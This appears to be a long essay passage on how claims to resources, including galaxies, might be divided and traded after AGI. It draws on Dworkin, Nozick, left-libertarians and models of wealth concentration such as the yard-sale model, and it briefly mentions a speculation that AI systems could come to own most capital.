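Even after a perfect auction, the envy test soon fails. One person's crops do badly while her neighbour's thrive, and she would rather have the neighbour's farm. Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of luck. Option luck is the outcome of a deliberate gamble whose risk the person should have foreseen and could have declined. Brute luck is the outcome of risks that nobody took deliberately, such as the risk of being hit by a meteorite. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023), a later version of the notes, explains the treatment of option luck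 with two professors who play the same game in a casino. One leaves with far more chips than the other. The loser envies the winner's chips, but he had the same resources and took the same gamble, so in Dworkin's view they are still equals.

Insurance can turn brute luck into option luck. If a farmer could have insured her crops at a fair price and chose not to, she took a gamble. Some misfortunes, such as being born with a disability, strike before a person can buy insurance. For these, Dworkin asks how much cover people would have bought if they had equal resources and all faced the same risk. He would have the government collect those premiums as taxes and pay out to the unlucky. Libertarians object that this enforces a contract nobody signed.

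Many of the inequalities that might follow an equal division are fairly easy to judge on Dworkin's view. If Ana sells her claim and spends the money on a decade of travel while Ben lives frugally and keeps his, Dworkin accepts the resulting gap because it reflects what each of them wanted. He also accepts the gap if the price tripled after Ana sold, provided both knew that it might rise or fall. Suppose instead that Ben's AI adviser had found out that Ana's region was unusually rich in usable matter, and she had no way of learning this. Her loss then looks more like brute luck, because she did not take a gamble that she should have foreseen, though Nozick would still count the sale as just.

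A region that turns out to be nearly empty is a harder case. If people had to keep the regions they received, ending up with an empty one is brute luck. If they could have exchanged their regions for a small share in all of them, anyone who kept a single region was gambling. Dworkin would therefore accept more of the later inequality if claims could be traded than if they could not, because people would have had the chance to avoid the risk.

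The hardest problem for Dworkin was talent. If two people work equally hard on equal plots, the more gifted farmer will still end up much richer. Dworkin thought this was unfair, and much of his theory deals with how to compensate for it. If AI does nearly all the farming, differences in talent will matter much less. A person's wealth would depend more on her choices, luck and family.

Free exchange can't violate a rule that covers only starting shares, and Vallentyne points out that almost any principle, egalitarian or not, could set those shares. The planners might even give Chamberlain fewer resources than everyone else to offset his talent. Dworkin thought it barely coherent to require fairness only at the start. He argued that if unequal luck is a reason to start people off equally, it is still a reason for equality later.

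### The children of the people who sold

Suppose Ana sells her claim, spends the money, and twenty years later has a daughter, Mia. Ana has no complaint, because she chose to sell and got what she paid for. But Mia had no part in that choice, and it is clearly brute luck for her that she starts life with no claim while Ben's son will inherit two.

Gifts between generations are a problem for any view that a fair start justifies what follows. Vallentyne points out that Nozick's Chamberlain example includes only market exchanges, so someone could accept it and still support heavy taxes on gifts and bequests to give later generations a fair start too. Nozick would reject such taxes because he opposed all restrictions on voluntary transfers. Vallentyne finds Nozick's position plausible for a single generation, but much less so once parents can pass on everything to their children.

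Left-libertarians try to solve the problem while still holding that each person fully owns her body and her labour. They argue that natural resources, by contrast, belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* adds that abandoned goods, such as the estate of a monk who has renounced his possessions, should count as natural resources. Steiner similarly argues that the dead have no rights, so a will cannot transfer anything. What a person leaves behind becomes unowned, and everyone has a claim to an equal share of it. Michael Otsuka, another left-libertarian, requires each generation to leave the next with at least as good an opportunity to acquire resources as it had itself. People then have something closer to a lifetime lease on the world than to permanent ownership. On either view, Mia would get a share of Ben's claims when he died.

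Right-libertarians reply that one of the main reasons people want property is to provide for their children. They can also point out that Steiner's argument covers only bequests. If Ben gives both claims to his son the day before he dies, he is still alive and has rights, and it seems odd that one day should make so much difference to what Mia receives. Otsuka's rule handles this case better because it concerns what remains for the next generation, not how Ben transferred the goods.

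A greater difficulty is that if people stopped dying of old age, a rule returning claims to the common stock at death would return very few. Vallentyne suggests another way to collect what later people are owed. Anyone who holds more than her share of natural resources could keep the excess and pay the others its market value, perhaps as a regular rent.

For example, ten people each have one claim worth $100, and Ben buys the other nine. Then ten children are born. An equal share of the $1,000 among twenty people is $50, so Ben owes the children $50 each, or $500 in all. At an interest rate of 5 percent, he could instead pay them a total of $25 a year. He owes the nine sellers nothing more, because they have already had their shares. In Vallentyne's view, limits on a right pass to whoever buys it, so Ben would owe the children even if he had bought the claims fairly. A buyer who expected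 the births would also have offered less, perhaps close to $50 a claim. The sellers would then have borne most of the cost of providing for the children.

This works only if the number of newcomers is fairly predictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes that people alive today can affect whether future people will exist and how many there will be. Human reproduction changes that number rather slowly. But if digital minds could be copied, and each copy counted as a person with its own claim, one person could make 90 billion copies of himself. In a world that began with ten billion people, an equal division would then owe the copies nine-tenths of all resources.

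To prevent this, the law could require whoever creates a person to provide the newcomer's share out of her own holdings. That would stop the enthusiast from taking other people's resources, but Ana, who has sold her claim and spent the money, could not lawfully have a child. Society could instead guarantee every newcomer a decent minimum but not an equal share. Mia would then be secure but would still start far behind Ben's son, which a strict egalitarian would find hard to accept.

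A copy of Ana made after the sale remembers selling the claim and thinking it was a good idea. But if Ana kept the money, the copy has neither the money nor the claim. It seems wrong to hold the copy to a bargain that gave her nothing, even if she would have made the same one. So for the purposes of distribution, she is probably closer to Mia than to Ana.

### The version that survives

Nozick's argument is strong in a narrower case than the one he described. Suppose a group of adults start with equal wealth of every kind, not just equal claims. The law has openly given them a full right to sell, they have similar information about what the claims are worth, and none of the resulting fortunes gives its owner power over other people. If Ana sells to Ben under these conditions and ends up poorer, the gap between them is not unjust to her. If the government had promised them both full ownership,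 it would wrong Ben by taking his gains to make them equal again.

This is an objection to egalitarians who would hand out fully tradable claims and confiscate the proceeds later, but not to building a cap, a levy or a limit on bequests into the claims from the day they are issued. It also doesn't show that Mia was treated fairly, or that Carla, who never sold her share, must accept that her vote no longer decides anything. But none of the replies to Nozick casts doubt on his prediction that people free to trade their claims will soon hold unequal numbers of them.

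## Who would sell a claim, who would buy, and at what price

If ten billion people each hold an identical claim, no one gains by swapping claims with someone else. For a claim to be sold, a buyer has to value it more than its holder does. Every holder has a lowest price at which she would sell, and every possible buyer has a highest price he would pay. If the holder's lowest price is below the buyer's highest, a sale at any price between them makes both better off in their own eyes.

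### Money and time

People who like galaxies equally may still trade claims to them if one person is richer. Suppose Ana has $100,000 and Ben has $10 million, and one more claim would please either of them as much as a 1 percent rise in wealth. Ana would sell a claim for anything above about $1,000, while Ben would pay up to about $100,000. If they settle on $10,000, the claim moves from Ana to Ben.

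This could account for many of the sales in the AI 2040 scenario, where some buyers made their fortunes before AGI. In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, Goldstein and Salib argue that trade moves resources to their highest-value users, regardless of who held them first. But they accept that efficiency measured in money can differ from welfare, because a dollar matters less to the rich. Ben is the highest-value user of Ana's claim only in the sense that he would pay the most for it.

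By the same arithmetic, a generous income for everyone would reduce sales. If Ana's wealth rose to $10 million, she too would want about $100,000 for her claim. The citizen's dividend in *Introducing Plan A* would make everyone rich well before anyone divided up space, so hardly anyone in that scenario would need to sell. If a government instead handed out tradable claims during the first wave of layoffs, before it paid any dividend, many people would have to sell to cover the rent, especially if they couldn't borrow. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell. Bad financial habits could also persist after people no longer needed cash. Trammell and Ho mention the worry that people used to living on wages, and to trusting the state to look after them, would save too little or invest badly.

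Impatience is another reason to sell. Suppose a claim on AI companies pays $10,000 a year forever. The claim is worth $100,000 ($10,000 ÷ 0.10) to someone who discounts future income at 10 percent a year, and $500,000 to someone who discounts it at 2 percent. An impatient holder and a patient buyer would both welcome a sale at $250,000.

Even slight impatience greatly reduces how much someone values a distant galaxy. Someone who discounts future benefits by a tenth of a percent a year values a benefit half as much for every 700 years or so that she has to wait. A probe would need at least 2.5 million years to reach the nearest large galaxy, which is about 3,600 halvings, so she would value receiving the whole reachable universe then less than receiving a cent today. Few people discount the future so consistently, and some who are impatient about the next decade may hardly distinguish a million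 years from a billion. But many people living ordinary lives on Earth would probably see no use for a distant galaxy.

Even a holder with no use for a galaxy would want the best price she could get for her claim, and she might wait years to sell if she expected the price to rise. The lowest price she would accept depends on what she thinks other people will pay, as well as on how much she wants the galaxy herself.

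### People who never have enough

Most people would find a second house less useful than the first, and a tenth more trouble than it was worth. Someone with linear preferences values every extra unit as much as the last. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if people deliberately decide how to use the resources of the cosmos, most of those resources will go to satisfying the preferences for which extra resources lose value most slowly. For example, a person who wants a comfortable life near her friends could sell almost all of a claim to two galaxies without missing it, while someone who wants as many happy lives as possible could always use another galaxy.

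The second kind of person need not be an altruist, because selfish preferences can be linear too. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want ever more shrines to himself. Forethought also notes that today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, but give away only about $50 billion a year. This is weak evidence about the future, but it gives little reason to expect that most buyers would be philanthropists.

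Some rich people already behave as if they will never have enough. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares and lets the company build more data centres instead of having it pay him dividends to spend. Trammell added that how much a person wants extra capital depends less on their particular tastes than on whether they ever have enough. Someone who insists on a human therapist and someone happy with an AI one will want extra capital about equally if their other wants run out at the same rate.

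Almost everyone may also have a reason to want more. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and so could keep a mind running for about a thousand times as long. If so, someone who simply wants to go on living would always have a reason to buy more. But the extra years would come at the end of an immensely long life, so anyone who discounts the future even slightly would give them almost no weight today. Only a buyer who is extremely patient as well as hard to satisfy would pay much for them.

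### Risk and disagreement

Even a very advanced civilisation might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose each of Ana's two galaxies has an even chance of being free. If Ben has linear preferences, he values the pair as much as one galaxy that is certainly free. Ana needs only one, and would much rather have the certain one, because there is a one-in-four chance that both of hers are taken. She might even give Ben a little extra to swap. Alternatively, she and many others could pool their galaxies and each take a small share of the pool, which would reduce everyone's risk and leave their claims equal.

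People also trade because they disagree about the facts. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, observes that much stock-market trading happens only because people disagree about what shares will be worth. If Ana sells her galaxy to Ben because she thinks it is empty, and it turns out to be rich, Ben profits at her expense. Forethought expects such trades to become less common once everyone has superintelligent advice. Some disagreements would probably remain, because perhaps no adviser could tell whether governments a thousand years from now will honour today's titles. A holder who was sure they wouldn't might sell hers for very little.

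### The Milky Way for everything else

Differences in people's moral views can also make trades possible, and Ord calls such exchanges "moral trade." In one of his examples, Victoria cares most about animal suffering and Paul about global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Neither changes the other's mind, but both think the deal makes the world better.

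Some moral trades leave one side with far more resources than the other. Forethought compares them to a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can buy most of them with a small fraction of the world's wealth, because nearly every other collector would rather have his money. Moorhouse and MacAskill then imagine a future in which most people hold common-sense moral views and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority take the Milky Way and build a society they consider close to ideal, while the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy. Each group gets a future nearly as good as possible by its own standards.

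Suppose there are ten billion people, one in a hundred of them utilitarian, and 20 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each. An equal division would give everyone two galaxies. After the trade, each utilitarian would have about 200 galaxies and everyone else about ten stars, a ratio of roughly two trillion to one. This could happen without anyone selling out of poverty, ignorance or impatience.

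This is probably the strongest example for Nozick's case. An egalitarian who measures equality by the number of galaxies each person owns would have to condemn a trade that gave nearly everyone almost all they wanted. But the example assumes that the majority want nothing beyond the Milky Way. If their descendants would have liked more, the deal looks much less generous to them.

It also leaves the price open. If every original claim included an equal share of the Milky Way, the utilitarians would have started with 1 percent of it, or about a billion stars. The majority would be giving up nearly 20 billion galaxies for them, and could surely ask for more. Ord points out that a voluntary trade must leave each side at least as well off, by its own standards, as it would have been without one. Many bargains meet that condition, so the parties would have to negotiate. The utilitarians might get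 the galaxies for very little if they bargained as a single buyer, but if they bid against one another, most of the gain would go to the sellers. The majority might also ask for promises about how the utilitarians would treat the inhabitants of the distant galaxies.

The form of the claims would matter too. If everyone owned a ten-billionth of every galaxy, a utilitarian who wanted the whole of Andromeda would need to buy from billions of people, and one stubborn holder could block the deal. Goldstein and Salib argue that such fragmented ownership counts against giving everyone an equal share of space. But they also expect AI to make bargaining far easier, which weakens the objection. Planners could avoid most of the problem by giving each person whole galaxies.

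### When there is nothing to trade

Suppose instead that Ana and Ben both have linear preferences, neither cares when the benefits arrive, and they can exchange only a fixed stock of galaxies. Any deal that gives one of them more galaxies leaves the other with fewer, so the other would refuse it. This holds even if Ana cares about galaxies far more strongly than Ben does, because she has nothing else to offer him. Their equal division would last without anyone enforcing it, contrary to Nozick's prediction.

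Even with linear preferences, Ana and Ben will keep the equal division only if they also agree about the relative value of everything else they could exchange. If they also own land on Earth, and Ben would give up ten acres for a galaxy while Ana would give up only one, they will trade.

People with similar values can therefore have less to trade than people with different values. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both think worship is the most important thing, but they worship different gods. Each wants as many resources as possible for worship, and no act of worship serves both gods. Claudia cares mostly about the environment, so either of them could probably strike a better deal with her than with each other. Sometimes two groups can satisfy both their values with the same resources. For example, people who want bliss and people who want wisdom could create a society whose members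 are both blissful and wise.

Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruists might be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If all altruists have linear preferences, this implies that about one person in ten does. If that tenth bought every other claim and divided the purchases evenly, a billion people would hold ten claims each and have no further reason to trade with one another. That would be a long way from oligarchy, but in practice the richest would probably buy far more than the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that wealth and AI-assisted reflection could give many more people linear preferences, so some of those who sold early might later want their galaxies back.

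Goldstein and Salib object that the no-trade argument treats the total stock of resources as fixed. The universe's expansion puts more galaxies out of reach every year, so anyone who speeds up settlement increases the amount there is to share. One civilisation might specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers. New inventions could also let people get more out of the resources they already have.

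Suppose Ana's and Ben's civilisations each need a propulsion design and a computer design, and each design would take either civilisation a century. Working alone, they would both finish in 200 years. If they take one design each and swap, they finish in 100, and both reach galaxies that would otherwise have been lost. Even people with linear preferences would gain from this. But the swap leaves their holdings equal. Claims would become unequal only if one side had more to offer and took galaxies in exchange. If everyone could use equally good AI, large differences in what they could offer might be rare, though Goldstein and Salib point out that even civilisations at very different levels of technology can gain by trading.

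### What a galaxy might cost

By one person's rough guess from 2026, an average galaxy would sell for the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today. The upper figure assumes that the 20 billion reachable galaxies are together worth as much as everything people now own, about $500 trillion. If they were worth only as much as the roughly $260 trillion that people can readily invest, the price would be $13,000 per galaxy. The lower figure assumes that buyers pay 1 percent of the world's assets for all the galaxies, because if they paid less, some later government might call the sale unfair and cancel it, or shoot down the buyers' probes.

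If space were divided equally among today's eight billion people, each person's claim would cover 2.5 galaxies and be worth between $625 and $62,500. The higher figure equals the average person's wealth today because it is based on the assumption that space is worth as much as everything else, and both are divided among the same people.

*If stars were given out today* divides about $450 trillion of world wealth by the number of stars people might settle. If they can settle the whole reachable universe, a dollar buys about 4.4 million stars. If they never leave the Milky Way, one star costs about $4,500. The price of a star differs by a factor of 20 billion between the two cases, but an equal share for each of eight billion people would be worth about $56,000 in both. The main uncertainty is how much people would give up on Earth to get something in space, and neither calculation gives much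 evidence about it.

The prices of individual galaxies would also differ greatly from the average. Some galaxies are so far away that, by the time a probe arrived, it could no longer send anything back to Earth. People who wanted to visit or exchange ideas would pay very little for these distant galaxies and more for near ones.

The guess is given in dollars invested today because it stands for a share of world wealth. Someone who sets aside $25,000 now could buy a galaxy at the upper price only if her money grew as fast as everyone else's. Trammell argues that it might not, since many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private and open only to large investors. If she earned 5 percent a year for fifteen years while the world's wealth grew at 7 percent, her money would buy about three-quarters of a galaxy.

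Neither end of the range is a firm limit on what a single galaxy could sell for. The $25,000 figure limits the price only if somebody wants to buy every galaxy. If only a thousand ever came up for sale, competing collectors could pay $1 billion for each and spend just $1 trillion in total. The lower figure is even less firm, because a buyer who fears that a later government will cancel the sale will offer less. The lower price then makes the sale look more unfair and a cancellation more likely.

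### If everyone sold at once

UmamiCuboid, a commenter on the AI 2040 scenario, doubts that most people would or could sell their share of the universe. Giving everyone a share would flood the market with a new kind of capital. Even if most holders cared only mildly about their shares, there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell.

Today's billionaires have $16 trillion, so if they were the buyers and all eight billion holders sold at once, they could pay each holder at most $2,000. At $62,500 a claim, the top of the range, they could buy only 256 million claims, about 3 percent of the total, even if they spent everything they had, and UmamiCuboid would be right. But at $625 a claim, they could buy every claim for $5 trillion and keep more than two-thirds of their money.

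The shortage of money protects equality only if holders ask a high price, which makes it expensive for anyone to build up a large holding. The same sum buys a hundred times as many claims at the bottom of the price range as at the top. Holders who accept low offers give up their claims for little money and leave the buyer with enough to make the next offer.

Real holders would differ in the lowest price they would accept, and the division can become extremely unequal even if most of them keep their claims. Suppose those prices range evenly from nothing to $50,000, and the billionaires spend their whole $16 trillion at a single price. That price would be $10,000, and 1.6 billion people would sell. The other four-fifths of holders would refuse, much as UmamiCuboid expects, but a few thousand buyers would own a fifth of all the claims, or hundreds of thousands each.

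Buyers could also spread their purchases over time. If the billionaires spent only the $800 billion a year that their wealth might earn, they could buy every claim in a little over six years at $625 each. At $62,500 each it would take them 625 years, but buyers who no longer died of old age might be willing to wait. Economic growth would not necessarily speed this up, because if the holders grew rich as fast as the buyers, they would want more for their claims.

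Which of these prices holders get could depend on what they expect one another to do. If Ana thinks almost everyone will refuse to sell, she has good reason to wait for a better offer. If she thinks billions of people are about to sell, she will want to sell first, even if she would have been happy to keep her claim at a steady price. The result could resemble a bank run, and the people who most needed cash or knew least about the market would probably do worst. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* notes that many Russians sold their shares in former state companies cheaply after the Soviet Union collapsed.

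Competition among buyers would help holders get a better price. If every holder would accept $1,000, a single buyer would have no reason to offer more, but rivals with $16 trillion between them could bid the price up to $2,000. The AI 2040 supplement suggests a waiting period before anyone may sell. This would give holders time to learn what their claims might be worth, but if it ended for everyone on the same day, billions of people could try to sell at once. A government that wanted holders to get a good price would do better to stagger the dates.

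## How holdings concentrate once trading begins

Ana and Ben are still equally rich just after she sells him her claim at a fair price. Whether they are equally rich a century later depends on what they earn, how much they spend and how lucky they are.

### If everyone earned the same return

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses another blogger's argument that AGI would freeze the distribution of wealth. Once AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can get rich through a good job or a good idea. Everyone can consult an equally good AI adviser, so everyone earns about the same return. At a return of *r* a year, a fortune of *W* grows to *W*(1 + *r*)ᵗ after *t* years, so all fortunes grow by the same factor and each person's share of the total stays the same.

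People usually offer this as a warning that a billionaire who entered the AGI era far ahead would stay far ahead, perhaps forever, and someone who entered it with nothing would never catch up. But by the same arithmetic, ten billion equal fortunes that grow at the same rate would still be equal after a thousand years. People could swap galaxies for houses or company shares, so the claims would soon be unequal, as Nozick predicted. His prediction would be wrong about wealth, though, because nobody would become richer than anyone else.

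In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, the freeze requires that everyone face the same tax rate, save at the same rate and earn the same return, and that nobody have a sudden gain or loss. The essay measures inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. From today's starting point, these conditions might hold the coefficient for income at about 0.95, far above the highest on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. From an equal start, they would hold it at 0. But Trammell and Patel expect people to keep saving at different rates and earning different returns.

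### A difference of two percentage points

Suppose Ana and Ben each have $1 million and earn the same return. Every year Ana spends 3 percent of her wealth and Ben spends 1 percent of his. After *t* years, the ratio of his wealth to hers is (0.99/0.97)ᵗ, which is about 7.7 to 1 after 100 years and 59 to 1 after 200. The return cancels out of the ratio, so it grows just as fast in a stagnant economy as in one that doubles every year.

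If one person in a hundred saves like Ben and everyone else saves like Ana, the people who save like Ben own about 37 percent of all wealth after 200 years and 97 percent after 400. In a population of ten billion, that group would still include 100 million people with equal fortunes. Saving alone would produce a single owner only if one person were more patient than everybody else.

The economist Frank Ramsey similarly conjectured in 1928 that a society whose members differed in patience would eventually divide into two classes, with the most patient owning all the capital and everyone else living at subsistence. Nothing so extreme has happened, partly because capital accumulation has tended to correct itself. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as savers add hammers, each hammer earns less and the workers who swing them earn more. Trammell cites a review of 2,419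 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Robots that can swing the hammers would remove this correction, because Ana would no longer earn wages that Ben's saving could raise.

Heirs have also limited family fortunes by spending them. Trammell expects this to be the only limit left after full automation, and expects rich families to try to remove it too. They could use trusts that stop descendants from spending their inheritance quickly, or AI systems that commit to a plan more firmly than people can. An heir who did spend everything would have almost no way to earn it back.

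Under the heading "Long views win", Forethought also argues that people who care about the distant future as much as the present save more and may have more children, so people with their values could come to control most resources over time. This might favour altruists, who have a reason to save if they can help more people later, but it would favour patient misers and fanatics just as much.

Forethought also points out that differences in saving may take too long to matter. After 30 years, Ben is still less than twice as rich as Ana. If people make the most important decisions about the long-term future within a generation, and those decisions last, differences in saving will hardly have affected who makes them. Trade could move resources to patient people much faster.

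The differences in saving would also have to persist. If Ana and Ben exchanged habits every ten years, the gap between them would keep closing. People change a good deal between 20 and 60, and it is hard to know whether someone aged 400 would still have the spending habits she had at 40. But if even a small minority stayed frugal throughout, perhaps by giving their AI systems instructions they could not reverse, they would eventually own most of the wealth.

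### The same adviser, different risks

People who get equally good advice can still earn unequal returns, because they differ in how much risk they want to take. Suppose people can invest in 100 ventures in sequence, each with an even chance of tripling the money put into it or losing all of it, and exactly 50 succeed. Someone who puts 5 percent of her current wealth into each venture ends up about nine times as rich as she began. Someone who puts in 25 percent ends up about 360 times as rich. At 50 percent she finishes where she started, and if she puts in everything, she loses it all at the first failure.

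The Kelly rule, a formula for maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, gives 25 percent as the best long-run choice here. Trammell notes that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest in roughly this way will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end. But the rule need not suit everyone. A cautious person may be content to become nine times as rich, and would hate the swings in wealth on the way to becoming 360 times as rich.

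Luck matters as well. If Ana and Ben both put 25 percent into each of their own ventures, and 55 of his succeed but only 45 of hers, he ends up 1,024 times as rich as she does, even though they had the same adviser, rule and odds. They could have avoided this by pooling their money, and if everyone held a small piece of every venture, everyone would get the same result. So the distribution stays the same only if people diversify. Some may not want to, because someone who hopes to own a thousand galaxies won't get them from an index fund that everyone else also holds.

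### A fair coin and one winner

In 2002, the physicist Anirban Chakraborti proposed what later became known as the yard-sale model, in which people have the same skill and the same odds, but one of them still ends up with everything. People meet in random pairs to trade. If they exchange things of equal value, neither gets richer, but in practice one of them often pays too much or accepts too little. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, mention unequal information and irrational expectations as possible reasons. The model represents all such mistakes with the toss of a fair coin. The winner takes a fixed fraction of what the poorer of the two owns, so nobody risks more than she has.

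Suppose Ana and Ben start with $100 each and the stake is 20 percent. Ben wins the first toss, so he has $120 and Ana has $80. The next stake is 20 percent of her $80, or $16. If she wins, she has $96, so one loss and one win have cost her $4. If she keeps trading with people richer than herself, each win and loss together multiply her wealth by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. After 50 wins and 50 losses, she has 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13 percent, of what she started with.

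Each trade is settled by a fair coin toss, so a trader neither gains nor loses on average. But she has a small chance of a long winning streak that would make her very rich, and a large chance of ending up much poorer. Boghosian and colleagues explain that a richer trader risks a smaller part of his wealth on each toss, so he can survive a longer run of losses. They had already proved that the Gini coefficient in this model never falls and approaches 1. An equal start doesn't prevent this, because the first toss makes holdings unequal. *Wealth Inequality in Agent-Based Economies* (2025) reports that the basic model ends with one person owning everything, whatever the initial distribution.

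Boghosian and colleagues then add a tax. Everyone regularly pays the same small percentage of their wealth into a common pot and gets back an equal share of it. If average wealth is $100 and the rate is 1 percent, someone with $20 pays 20 cents and gets back $1, while someone with $1,000 pays $10 and gets back $1. As long as both traders have equal odds, any such tax, however low, prevents one person from taking everything.

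Keeping people nearly equal requires a much higher tax. Boghosian and colleagues fitted a formula that relates the tax to the final Gini coefficient. If each trade puts 10 percent of the poorer party's wealth at stake, the formula implies that a coefficient of 0.5 requires a tax of about a quarter of a percent per trade. A coefficient of 0.25 requires about 1.5 percent, and 0.1 requires more than 9 percent. The coefficient for wealth is between 0.6 and 0.8 in most countries, and 0.25 or less in most of the few remaining hunter-gatherer societies.

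The tax may also fail if the richer trader is more likely to win. A second version of the model gives him an advantage that grows with the gap in wealth. If this advantage, measured on the same scale as the tax, is smaller than the tax, nobody ends up with a lasting share of total wealth. If it is larger, the richest person keeps a share equal to one minus the ratio of the tax to the advantage. He keeps a fifth of all wealth if the advantage is 25 percent larger than the tax, and half if it is twice as large. After AGI, such an advantage might come from a better AI adviser, so the frozen-distribution argument depends heavily on everyone having an equally good one.

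Another way to prevent the collapse is to tilt the odds towards the poorer party. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (Greenberg and Gao, 2023) gives a formula for the tilt required. At a stake of 20 percent, the poorer party has to win slightly more than 55 of every 100 tosses, the rate at which her percentage gains and losses balance over a long series of trades.

If people trade only with their neighbours, most variants produce several local winners instead of one. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) describes a result by Börgers and Greengard in which no two wealthy people are neighbours. Colonies around distant stars might be somewhat similar, since bargaining is hard when a reply takes a thousand years.

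### How far to trust the model

The yard-sale model leaves out most of what people do with wealth. Nobody in it produces or consumes anything, nobody is born or dies, and the total never changes. In an ordinary sale both sides usually gain, because each prefers what she gets to what she gives up, but the model includes only the wealth that changes hands when someone pays the wrong price. People in the model also can't notice that they keep losing and stop trading. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) adds that the model's final state, in which one person owns everything, does not match real wealth data, and that the distributions leading up to it also fit poorly unless modellers add taxes and extra advantages for the rich. With those additions and an allowance for debt, Greenberg and Gao report a remarkably good fit to American data. But a model with several adjustable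 parts can fit one country's wealth distribution without correctly explaining it.

The model probably does support the modest conclusion that equal ability and fair odds are not enough to keep people equal if their gains and losses are proportional to what they own and nothing narrows the resulting gaps. How quickly they become unequal depends on how much they risk on each trade. If good advice reduced the stake from 20 percent to 1 percent of the poorer party's wealth, she would need about 41,000 trades, half won and half lost, to fall to the same 13 percent. At one trade a week, that would take almost 800 years. An AI agent trading for her could make that many trades in a day, though its mistakes would presumably be far smaller than 1 percent of her wealth.

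### Larger investors, higher returns

Some investments are worth making only on a large scale. Spending $1 million to find out whether an unlisted company's technology works can make sense for someone investing $1 billion, but not for someone investing $10,000. Trammell takes this point from the economist Thomas Piketty, who found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. Trammell adds that private companies closed to small investors hold a growing share of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent in recent figures, perhaps because more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge.

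If everyone starts with equal holdings, nobody is a large investor, so the advantages of investing at scale can't create the first gap in wealth. But they can widen a gap that saving, luck or the purchase of other people's claims has already created. Returns might be very high in a fully automated economy. If a large investor earned 40 percent a year and a small one 30 percent, the ratio between their fortunes would grow tenfold about every 31 years, even if neither spent anything.

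Small investors could respond by pooling their money. A million people with $10,000 each could form a $10 billion fund and pay for the same research. AI might make such funds cheap to run and private companies easier to value. Trammell thinks this could narrow the gap in returns but doubts that it would close it. Pooling would also concentrate control over investment. Trammell says that if nothing stood in the way, people would want to hand all their capital to a few managers in return for a proportional share of the profits. Those managers would then decide what to build, even if everyone's wealth stayed equal.

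Trammell and Patel predict that the richest and most patient investors will end up with nearly everything. This follows fairly directly from their assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about those assumptions. For the prediction to hold, AI and robots must replace human labour completely, governments must redistribute little, and the world must stay stable enough for fortunes to survive wars and revolutions. People must also remain in charge of their investments and be the main owners of capital.

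The assumption that people own the capital may be the least secure. A comment below the essay argues that AI systems would end up with nearly all capital, because a rapid transition creates new kinds of assets that they would understand better than people. An AI that could legally own property could also be a more patient saver than any human, since it might have no reason to spend its money. Wealth could then stay equal among people while their combined share of the total fell towards zero.

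### Rockefeller, Carnegie and the fortunes that follow

Goldstein and Salib think such predictions repeat a mistake Karl Marx made about industrialisation. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. One reason is that an owner of oil doesn't own every new idea for using it. If he holds out for too high a price, he encourages others to invent substitutes. Democratic governments can also break up companies that become too powerful, as the American government did with Standard Oil.

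But this is evidence about companies, and a company can decline without ruining the people who once owned it. A shareholder who sees that steel has no future can sell and buy something else. Carnegie sold his company in 1901 to the financiers who were setting up U.S. Steel, and then gave most of the money away. U.S. Steel's later history is therefore weak evidence of how long a fortune lasts if its owner wants to keep it.

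Goldstein and Salib argue that trade moves resources to the users who value them most. This is reassuring if the first owner is a company that claimed a thousand galaxies and doesn't know what to do with them, because trade would break up its holding. It is less reassuring after an equal division, because the people who value galaxies most may be the few who always want more, and trade would then concentrate everyone else's shares in their hands.

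Their point about invention is stronger, at least for the past. New companies often grow by taking customers from old ones, and their founders and early employees become rich. As a result, some of the largest new fortunes don't go to the largest old investors. Trammell expects that to end when the entrepreneurs are AI systems, since an AI system's owner would get the founder's share. A new technology could still destroy an old company, but the same people might own both. Galaxies are also harder to replace than oil. Better technology can get more out of each star, but nobody can invent a substitute for matter and energy in general.

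Large families used to break up fortunes too. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild gets a sixteenth. Astral Codex Ten considers whether this could happen after AGI, when robot nannies and artificial wombs might let a rich person have thousands of children. Some might, but the fortunes of those who didn't would stay whole. If nobody died of old age, children would get only what their parents chose to give them.

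### Concentration when nobody can sell a claim

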